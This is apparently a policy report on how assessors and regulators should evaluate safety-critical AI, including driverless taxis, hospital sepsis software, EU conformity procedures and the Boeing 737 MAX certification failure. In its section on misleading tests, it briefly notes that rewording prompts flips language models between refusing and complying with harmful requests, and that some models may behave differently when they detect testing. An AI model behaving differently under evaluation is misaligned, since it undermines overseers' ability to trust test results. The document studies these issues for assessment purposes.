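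They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the line to predict later failure rates. For one experimental program, the line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. The reliability calculation then assumes that the programs fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a taxi that uses two networks trained on similar images.

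The argument treats the software as a black box, so it applies to learned software as much as to ordinary code. It has one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly by a computer. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years, though somebody still has to know the right answer to every test.

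Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". When a provider claims that a learned component fails only once in a billion hours, most of that claim has to rest on something other than test results, and the assessor should ask what that other basis is.

### Counting milder events

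Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, US drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches those rates by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. A large trial fleet could drive some of these distances.

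The weak point is inferring the death rate from the injury rate. Human drivers cause about one death for every 71 reported injuries, but software may fail in different situations. Suppose a fleet halves the injury rate, but most of its remaining injuries happen when it fails to detect pedestrians while travelling fast. If one death occurs for every 30 injuries, the fleet causes 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do. The assessor should therefore ask for injuries by severity and by type of victim, because a fall in minor collisions is little evidence that pedestrians are safer.

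The human figures are also incomplete, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate the true rates at 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A taxi company's sensors record every bump, so a comparison with police reports makes the taxis look worse than they are.

### Simulated miles

A company can simulate a billion miles of driving in a few weeks, including situations too dangerous to stage on a real road. Ullrich and colleagues see this as a major advantage, but they want developers to return gradually to real vehicles, correcting both the simulator and the car as they go.

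The no-failure rule applies to checks of a simulator against reality. Suppose the company runs 300 scenarios both in the simulator and on a track, and never finds one that the car passes in simulation but fails on the track. At 95% confidence, such disagreements could still occur in up to 1% of scenarios. If the car then fails one in a million simulated scenarios, its real failure rate could still be close to one in a hundred. More simulated miles won't reduce this uncertainty because they all share the simulator's errors, so simulation is better evidence that a car has a fault than that it has none.

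### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by concentrating on the cases most likely to cause a failure. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ that favours danger, then corrects for this by giving each failure the weight $w = f/q$, where $f$ is the scenario's real frequency:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{failures}} w$$

Say a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in one trip in 100,000. The tester puts such a pedestrian into half of 10,000 simulated trips, and the car fails in 50 of them. Each failure has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimate is

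$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.00002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

or one failure in ten million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million simulated trips to see a single one.

The estimate depends on how often the tester assumed pedestrians step out. If they really do so in one trip in 20,000, the true failure rate is five times as high as the estimate. Failures in the ordinary half of the sample are a worse problem because each has a weight of about 2, so a single one would add 0.0002 to the estimate and raise it 2,000-fold. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) makes the general objection that a few bad samples with large weights can throw the whole estimate off. Even if the tester sees no failures in the 5,000 ordinary trips, that only shows that the failure rate in ordinary traffic is below about 0.06%. Importance sampling therefore suits hazards that the engineers already know about, but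 it can't show that the rest of the driving is safe.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

Kalra and Paddock calculated their figures as if nothing were known about the car before road testing. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts their conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Design reviews, track tests and the record of earlier versions are evidence too, and Bayesian statistics can combine them with road tests.

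A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors have grounds for a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience can largely determine the result without anyone noticing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. The assessor states only a limited prior belief about the failure rate, and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

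A simple case shows how this works. The assessor is willing to say, with probability $\theta$, that the car's death rate is no higher than $p_0$, which is a tenth of the limit $p$. In the least favourable prior, the rate is exactly $p_0$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

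$$\frac{\theta e^{-p_0 n}}{\theta e^{-p_0 n} + (1-\theta) e^{-pn}}$$

With the 2025 death rate as the limit, reaching 95% takes these distances:

| Assessor's starting probability $\theta$ | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the car needs as much driving as the simple rule requires. Starting at 90% cuts the driving by almost three-quarters, and starting at 95% removes the need for it altogether. But an assessor who starts at 90% has settled most of the question before the road test, so the main issue becomes whether the earlier evidence justifies that figure. The provider should not be the one who chooses it. A death during the test also adds far more driving than it does under the simple rule. It divides the odds in the car's favour by at least ten, which takes another 230 million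 miles without a death to make up.

Conservative methods can also handle doubts about whether the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can include those doubts in the calculation. Doing so usually requires a longer test or a weaker claim.

### Proof for small networks

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs no tester would think of. One exact method divides the range into regions until each is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the unsafe regions. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, report that this method is practical only for networks of around 300 neurons, and that on some aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks it had not finished after 24 hours. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with network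 size.

Many proofs also establish less than they seem to. They commonly address local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on all nearby inputs. Proof is most useful for a small component with a clear specification, such as a monitor that triggers braking when the distance ahead is too short for the car's speed.

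### Levy and Perl's sampling method

For the sampling stage of their proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl use two tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA estimates how often small random disturbances make the network fail on one input:

1. Choose an image that the network classifies correctly, such as a pedestrian.
2. Make many copies, typically 1,000, each with small random changes to its pixels.
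3. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and test again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
5. Count how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the level that counts as a failure, and read the probability of failure off the bell curve.

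In Levy and Katz's example, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and a wrong answer counts as a failure above 0.60. The gap is $(0.60 - 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71$ standard deviations, so about 4.3% of disturbed copies should fail. (The paper prints 1.741, which gives 4.1%.)

The method is fast and needs no access to the network's weights. It also lets testers compare failure rates between categories. On a standard set of small photographs, Levy and Katz found that the network failed on 2.9% of disturbed images of cats and 0.6% of disturbed images of trucks. A carmaker that found such a gap between pedestrians and lorries would know which category needed more work.

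The method is less reliable for certifying a rate of one in a billion, because it then relies on the far tail of the bell curve, about six standard deviations out. Normally none of the 1,000 copies will fall near there, so the test in step 4 cannot check the curve's shape in that region. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, the true failure rate is more than five times the calculated rate.

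The normal distribution is often a poor fit. Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of Levy and Katz's 10,000 images had normally distributed scores. With it, the tool completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another. An assessor should ask about the incomplete runs, since they may involve the difficult images.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz checked RoMA against exact counting on small networks and found errors of at most 1%. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times the proposed limit. Levy and Perl cite a further check, on text with typing errors, where failures were also common. The scores were not normally distributed, but the estimate of 94.44% was still close to the true figure of 94.61%.

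The second tool, gRoMA, extends the result from one image to a whole category. It runs RoMA on a sample of images and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives the margin of error. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) used 100 images per category and a margin of 5%. Their scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, so the margin was at least ten times the failure rates they were estimating.

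A more serious limitation is that gRoMA skips any image that the network misclassifies before noise is added. The network in the experiment misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images, and those errors do not lower its score. In a braking system, missing a pedestrian in perfect light would not count as a failure. gRoMA also tests only random noise around chosen images, so the result does not cover unfamiliar scenes or deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl acknowledge both exclusions.

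They also state that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples it needs to certify a rate of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence. They don't give the number. For a margin $t$ and a permitted error probability $\alpha$, it is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2} = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

The no-failure rule needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^9$$

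A computer that checks a million images a second would need about 73,000 years for the first and 77 minutes for the second. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it doesn't account for how rare the failures are, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative, but at this limit it makes their certificate impossible to obtain in practice.

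Even the smaller number, 4.6 billion images, is out of reach in practice, because the images would have to be independent pictures of pedestrians, each with a verified correct answer. Perturbed copies of the same few thousand photographs don't qualify. RoMA is useful for comparing two versions of a network or finding the categories where a network is weak, but an assessor should not accept a certificate of one failure in a billion that is based on it.

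### Large tests that mislead

More data shrinks the random error in a result, but leaves untouched any error that comes from testing the wrong thing. Epic, a US company that sells hospital record systems, had developed software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan:

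| Result at Michigan | Number |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Share of alerts that were right | About 1 in 8 |

Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis software, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Only 183 of the patients the software flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts seldom gave doctors new information.

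Epic objected that the study left out the adjustments a hospital should make before using the software. In October 2022 STAT, a US health news site, reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 results therefore describe an old version, but its failure is still instructive. An antibiotic order shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, so software that uses it can look accurate on stored records but be of little help on a ward.

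A small local test would have exposed the problem. Michigan sees 100 sepsis cases in about 1,500 stays. A detection rate of 33% measured on that many cases has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which rules out a true rate of 80%. Any hospital that buys ward software could run such a test on its own records before switching on the alerts.

Leaked test items also inflate scores. Suppose ward software misses 10% of deteriorating patients, and the standard allows 8%. If a fifth of the test records were also in the training data, and the software gets all of those right, it misses 10% of the remaining four-fifths. Its measured miss rate is then 8%, and it passes. A larger test with the same share of leaked records would only make the assessor more confident in the same wrong result. The assessor's best protection is to test on records created after the provider finished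 training.

With language models, the result can depend on how the tester words the question. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%. If an assessor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about chest pain in the same neat format, the test may cover many symptoms, but it covers only one way of asking, and frightened people don't write that way. The assessor should also draw the wording at random, including misspellings and half-finished sentences, and report how much the score changes between versions. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, and changing the wording alone won't fix that.

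### Reading a test report

An assessor can put these questions to any test report, whether it concerns taxis, ward software or a chatbot.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which version did the provider test? | Retraining or a new sensor since the test |
| What counts as a failure, and who decides? | Staff of the provider reclassify events after seeing them |
| How many independent trials were there? | The report counts images or readings instead of people or journeys |
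| How many failures occurred, and what upper limit follows? | "No failures" without a number of trials; divide 3 by that number to get the limit |
| When did the provider fix the length of the test and the pass mark? | The test ended soon after the result became favourable |
| Where do the data come from? | No results from the hospital or city that will use the system |
| What are the results for each group and condition? | Only an average, or a group with a few dozen cases |
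| Could the system have seen the test items in training? | Public test data, or records of the same patients in both sets |
| Which cases did the method skip? | The report leaves out failed runs or inputs that the system got wrong at the start |
| What carries the claim beyond the failures counted? | A simulator, assumed frequencies, a bell curve or a prior, with no calculation of what happens if it is wrong |
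| Does the score change with wording or format? | One template for every question |

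## Who should carry out the assessment

A provider's own engineers could put these questions to a test report, and they know the system better than anyone else. But their employer loses money if the answers are bad. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a problem, though they usually see less of the system and take longer. Governments have tried four arrangements:

| Assessor | Independence | Competence | Access | Speed | Cost |
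|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider (US vehicles) | None | Highest | Complete | No waiting | Low |
| A private body that the provider pays (EU notified bodies) | Partial | Varies between bodies | Whatever the procedure grants | Depends on the queue | Fees for the provider |
| A public authority (FDA review of medical devices) | Strong | Depends on whom it can hire | Mostly documents | Often slow | Fees and taxes |
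| Company staff acting for a public authority (US aircraft) | Weak | High | Complete for the staff, filtered for the authority | Fairly fast | Low for the state |

### Self-certification of driverless cars

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, yet Tesla certified that it meets all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One question is how far the certification depends on Tesla's own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

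Amazon's Zoox, whose taxi also lacks manual controls, asked NHTSA for approval first. The agency approved its petition in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thinks the audit shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

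NHTSA is rewriting these standards. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports eight rulemakings begun within a year, on equipment such as brake pedals, wipers and mirrors. The old standards stay in force until the agency finishes. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The proposal is some evidence against Tesla, because NHTSA would have little need to drop a requirement that did not apply to such cars.

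The dispute is about the car's equipment. The federal standards do not test whether driving software can detect a pedestrian. The US government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, a carmaker can certify a driverless car without showing that it drives safely.

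The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel had advanced the bill in February and that it would also override state laws on driverless cars. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", so a safety-case requirement would be unlike any of them. Under self-certification, NHTSA can check a windscreen by buying one and repeating the maker's test. Assessing a safety case takes judgement, so a company that certifies its own is judging its own argument. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, objected that the draft did not even require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive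 reported. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the responsible House committee had left major driverless-car provisions out of the wider vehicle-safety bill it had passed.

Self-certification also keeps the evidence private. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions about the Cybercab, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. NHTSA can still do its job with the full version, but independent engineers and the people who share Austin's streets with the cars cannot check either the company or the agency.

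Notice to the regulator can limit the danger. In the Cybercab case, NHTSA could begin its audit while few cars were in service because Tesla had given notice. A legislature that keeps self-certification could require providers to give such notice, along with their evidence, several months before release.

### The European procedures

The EU's AI Act contains two assessment procedures of its own. Under the first, internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and that its technical file shows the AI system complies too. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plans for the system match the file. Nobody outside the company reads the file unless an authority asks for it.

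The second procedure (Annex VII) brings in a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments:

1. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system, including its plans for monitoring the product after sale.
2. It examines the technical file and the data used for training and testing.
3. If the evidence is weak, it can demand more tests or run its own. It can ask for the trained model itself only after other reasonable means have failed.
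4. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data were the problem, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
5. After certification, it continues to audit the provider and can run further tests.

Annex VII would suit most safety-critical AI, but it is compulsory only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. Other uses listed in Annex III follow internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system. These uses include software that decides which emergency call gets an ambulance first, unless the software is also a medical device.

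When AI is part of a product that another EU law covers, the provider follows that law's procedure. Medical devices have procedures of their own, and most of the other product laws draw on a common set of modules:

| Module | What the notified body does | Audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | None |
| B with C | Examines the design, usually with a specimen | None |
| B with F | Also checks finished products against the approved type | None |
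| B with D or E | Also audits quality control in production (D) or final inspection (E) | Partial |
| G | Examines one individual product | None |
| H | Audits quality control from design to final testing, and keeps auditing | Full |
| H1 | Does the same and examines the design | Full |

Annex VII largely mirrors module H1, which Jacobs and colleagues found in only two of the product laws, those on lifts and cableways. Manufacturers can often choose a lighter module. For example, the builder of a large seagoing pleasure boat can combine module B with C, D, E or F, or use G or H alone. Three of these six options include no audit of the company.

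Suppose the boat uses a neural network to avoid swimmers. Under module B with C, the notified body examines the design and one boat. For a black-box system, or one that keeps learning, Jacobs and colleagues call such an examination inconclusive unless someone also assesses how the company deals with unforeseen behaviour. They also want continued surveillance, because an assessor can only see over time whether the company follows its own procedures. If the boat fails to detect a swimmer in choppy water, safety depends on whether anyone at the company reads the report and has the authority to act on it. Modules D and E help less than they appear to, because producing software means copying a file, and most dangerous mistakes happen earlier, during design and training.

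Jacobs and colleagues analysed the law before its 2026 amendment, when the Act added an examination of the technical file to whichever module applied, but no audit of the company. The European Commission's proposal would have added the audit and dropped the examination. Under module H, an assessor could then have approved a well-run company without examining its AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires both the audit and the examination, along with continued surveillance, which closes most of the gap.

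Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, and under the amended Act, adding high-risk AI does not remove this option. The standards must cover all the Act's requirements for the system, so few manufacturers can use the option until CEN and CENELEC finish them. After that, a manufacturer could again sell a learned safety component without any outside audit. Systems under internal control get no outside surveillance either. The amendment also leaves vehicles, aircraft and machinery to their own sectors' rules.

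### Too few assessors

Even a good assessment procedure needs enough people to carry it out. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission listed delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies among the threats to the AI Act. Some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

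If 900 medical devices with AI needed certificates and 20 designated bodies could each assess 15 a year, clearing the queue would take three years. Governments would be under pressure to designate weaker bodies or postpone the rules. The EU faced a similar shortage after its 2017 medical-device law required every notified body to apply for a new designation. Too few had obtained one in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028.

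The 2026 regulation is meant to avoid a repeat. Notified bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act, provided their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, a single application and assessment will cover both designations.

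The regulation's preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028. On that reading, the power helps providers that want an early certificate but expires six months before certificates become compulsory on 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules for AI in these products start to apply. The article sets only a deadline for applications, so a body might be able to continue while it waits for a decision. The Commission should settle this soon, because notified bodies are unlikely to hire AI specialists without knowing whether they may use them.

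Designation must also show that a body can do the work. Most notified bodies prove their competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks them against a standard. ISO/IEC 17065 is the preferred standard for Annex VII because it covers product certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers only audits of management systems, so bodies accredited to it must also prove that they understand the product. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements are generally adequate. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, so their approval of accreditation deserves more caution than their criticism of the modules.

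Two competent bodies can still examine the same ward software to different depths. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), by VDE, a German company that sells services in this field, describes a draft European standard that would specify the evidence for each requirement and give guidance on how deeply to audit. The standard's final text will matter as much as the number of assessors.

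### Review by a public authority

The FDA's own staff review most new medical devices that need clearance. A manufacturer cannot take its file to a more lenient agency, whereas in Europe it can choose among notified bodies. It pays the FDA a fee under a system set by Congress, whether or not the FDA clears the device. The fees still create some dependence, since the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every few years. One goal is to decide on most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer.

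Public review has its own weaknesses. FDA reviewers normally read the manufacturer's test results and do not run the software themselves, so they can miss flaws in the test data. An authority has to compete for machine-learning engineers with companies that pay far more. Public review can also be slow, as the history of drug approval showed.

### How delegated review failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

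An authority that lacks staff can let employees of the company being assessed make findings on the authority's behalf. The FAA has long done this with aircraft makers. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and \$1.8 billion. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that acted for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

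Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show what can go wrong. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, it added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software was conventional code, so engineers could have found the danger by reading the design. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

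US rules forbid aircraft designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft. Boeing avoided this requirement by rating an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this finding, but none of them reported it to the agency.

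Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. After flight tests, engineers raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended the function to low speeds, but key FAA staff kept working from the earlier description. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. As a result, the manuals did not explain MCAS to pilots, who had four seconds to respond to it.

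The employees who acted for the FAA were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

More direct control by the FAA might not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

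The aircraft returned to service after a grounding of 20 months in the United States. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilots. Congress changed the system of delegation in December 2020:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must examine the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on new, critical features.
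- The FAA approves each employee who acts for it, and managers may not interfere with them.

These reforms address the specific failures, but the employees still depend on Boeing for their pay. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, especially in decisions about salaries and layoffs.

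A driverless taxi company could easily repeat the MCAS mistakes. It might first describe remote staff as a backup, then come to rely on them whenever a road is blocked, while the assessor still works from the original description. An authority that delegates assessment should therefore require notice whenever a function is given more control or the system comes to depend on it more. The authority should always assess for itself how fast people will react.

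### When the assessed company pays

Delegates depend on the company for their salaries, and private assessors depend on it for future business. Suppose a lenient report raises an assessor's chance of keeping a client by $s$, and the client's future business is worth $F$. If the product proves dangerous, there is a chance $q$ that someone traces the harm to the careless assessment, which then costs the assessor $D$ in damages and lost reputation. Leniency pays when

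$$s \times F > q \times D$$

If future business is worth €3 million and $s$ is one half, the assessor gains €1.5 million. If $D$ is €20 million and $q$ is 5%, the expected cost is €1 million, so a dishonest assessor has an expected net gain of €0.5 million. An honest assessor may lose the client to a competitor.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, so staff could hide the evidence beforehand. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

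The most direct remedy is for the authority to choose the assessor, which brings $s$ close to zero. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about a safety case, so the effect on AI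 assessors might be smaller.

EU law now has a limited version of this remedy. For some high-risk systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. The scheme mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms. It excludes systems of the first kind when they relate to regulated products, so it does not cover ward software that is a medical device. The EU should extend the scheme to such products and have providers pay the fees into a common fund.

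Liability raises $D$ only if the assessor has enough insurance to pay and courts are willing to hold it responsible for a careless audit. Publication raises $q$ because outsiders can spot a weak assessment before anyone gets hurt. A public report should give the approved conditions, the test results in enough detail for others to check them, and any hazard the assessor did not resolve. The provider could withhold its code and training data but would have to justify any other omission to the authority.

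### Dividing the work

An authority can divide the assessment among several parties. For a driverless taxi, the company should run most of the tests, because it has the cars and the simulator. An outside body that the authority assigns should audit the company and repeat some of the tests. The authority itself should decide on new functions, human reactions and the final approval.

The assessor does not need to repeat many tests. If 5% of the scenarios the company scored as passes were really failures, an assessor who reran 59 of those scenarios, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The assessor has to choose the scenarios and keep the choice secret until the day of the test.

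## Releasing in stages, approving changes and withdrawing approval

Testing before release cannot practically run long enough to show that a driverless taxi will rarely kill anyone. An authority can still limit how many people an undiscovered fault could hurt by approving the service in stages and using the record of each stage to decide on the next.

### Matching exposure to evidence

By the no-failure rule, the true injury rate after $n$ miles without an injury could still be as high as $3/n$. If the next stage lasts $M$ miles, a car that dangerous would injure $3M/n$ people on average. An authority that will accept at most $H$ injuries in that case has to set

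$$M \le \frac{H \times n}{3}$$

With $H = 3$, the next stage can be as long as all the earlier ones together, so the total mileage can double at each gate. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. A plan for the taxi could look like this:

| Stage | Total miles at the end | Most injuries so far | Highest injury rate still possible, per million miles |
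|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, no passengers | 1 million | 0 | 3.0 |
| No driver, no passengers | 2 million | 0 | 1.5 |
| Company staff as passengers | 4 million | 0 | 0.75 |
| Public service in one district | 8 million | 1 | 0.59 |
| Public service across the city | 16 million | 5 | 0.66 |

While a safety driver is in the car, an event counts as an injury if a simulation shows that the car would have hurt someone if the driver had not taken over. Twenty cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would finish this stage in a year.

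A car with a fifth of the human injury rate would still have a 46% chance of injuring someone in the first four million miles. One injury should therefore extend the third stage to about 6.1 million miles in total rather than end the programme. The authority should publish that rule beforehand and accept that continuing after one injury will let a few more unsafe cars through.

After 16 million miles, the pace of release should depend on deaths. Driving that distance without a death is still consistent with a death rate 17 times the human average, so the total distance driven should keep doubling. Four more doublings bring the total to 256 million miles, close to the 272 million without a death needed to rule out a death rate above the human average.

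Miles should count only as evidence about the conditions in which the cars drove them. A fleet that has driven 16 million miles, all in dry weather, should start again with a small number of cars when it begins driving in rain, because it has no record in those conditions.

### Who opens and closes the gates

The authority should decide in advance which events stop the expansion:

| Event | Immediate effect |
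|---|---|
| A death or serious injury to which the car may have contributed | No expansion, and no driving in similar conditions until the authority has seen the full recording |
| More injuries than the stage permits | Return to the previous stage |
| The same dangerous mistake after the company reported a fix | Loss of the type of road or situation concerned |
| A misleading report | Return to safety drivers |

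The company can stop its cars at any time, but only the authority should be able to restart the expansion, after an assessor it has assigned reads the logs.

California already approves autonomous vehicles in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules from April 2026 under which a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. Cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase. Covington (2026), a law firm, puts the total before driverless deployment at 100,000. Even 100,000 miles without an injury would be consistent with a rate as high as 30 injuries per million miles, about 39 times the human rate, so the evidence of safety has to come mainly from the safety case, which the rules now require. The DMV has wide discretion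 in judging it because the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a company must rule out.

The DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. This power is more useful than the mileage minimum because it lets officials base the public's exposure on the company's record. A company that wants to charge fares also needs approval from the state's utilities commission. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) took from 28 January to 14 August to approve one Waymo filing, which Waymo supplemented in May. Requiring a second approval gives the state another chance to catch a problem, provided the agencies agree on which of them checks the driving.

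### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's account of the stages:

| Patients | Physician's role | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
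| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

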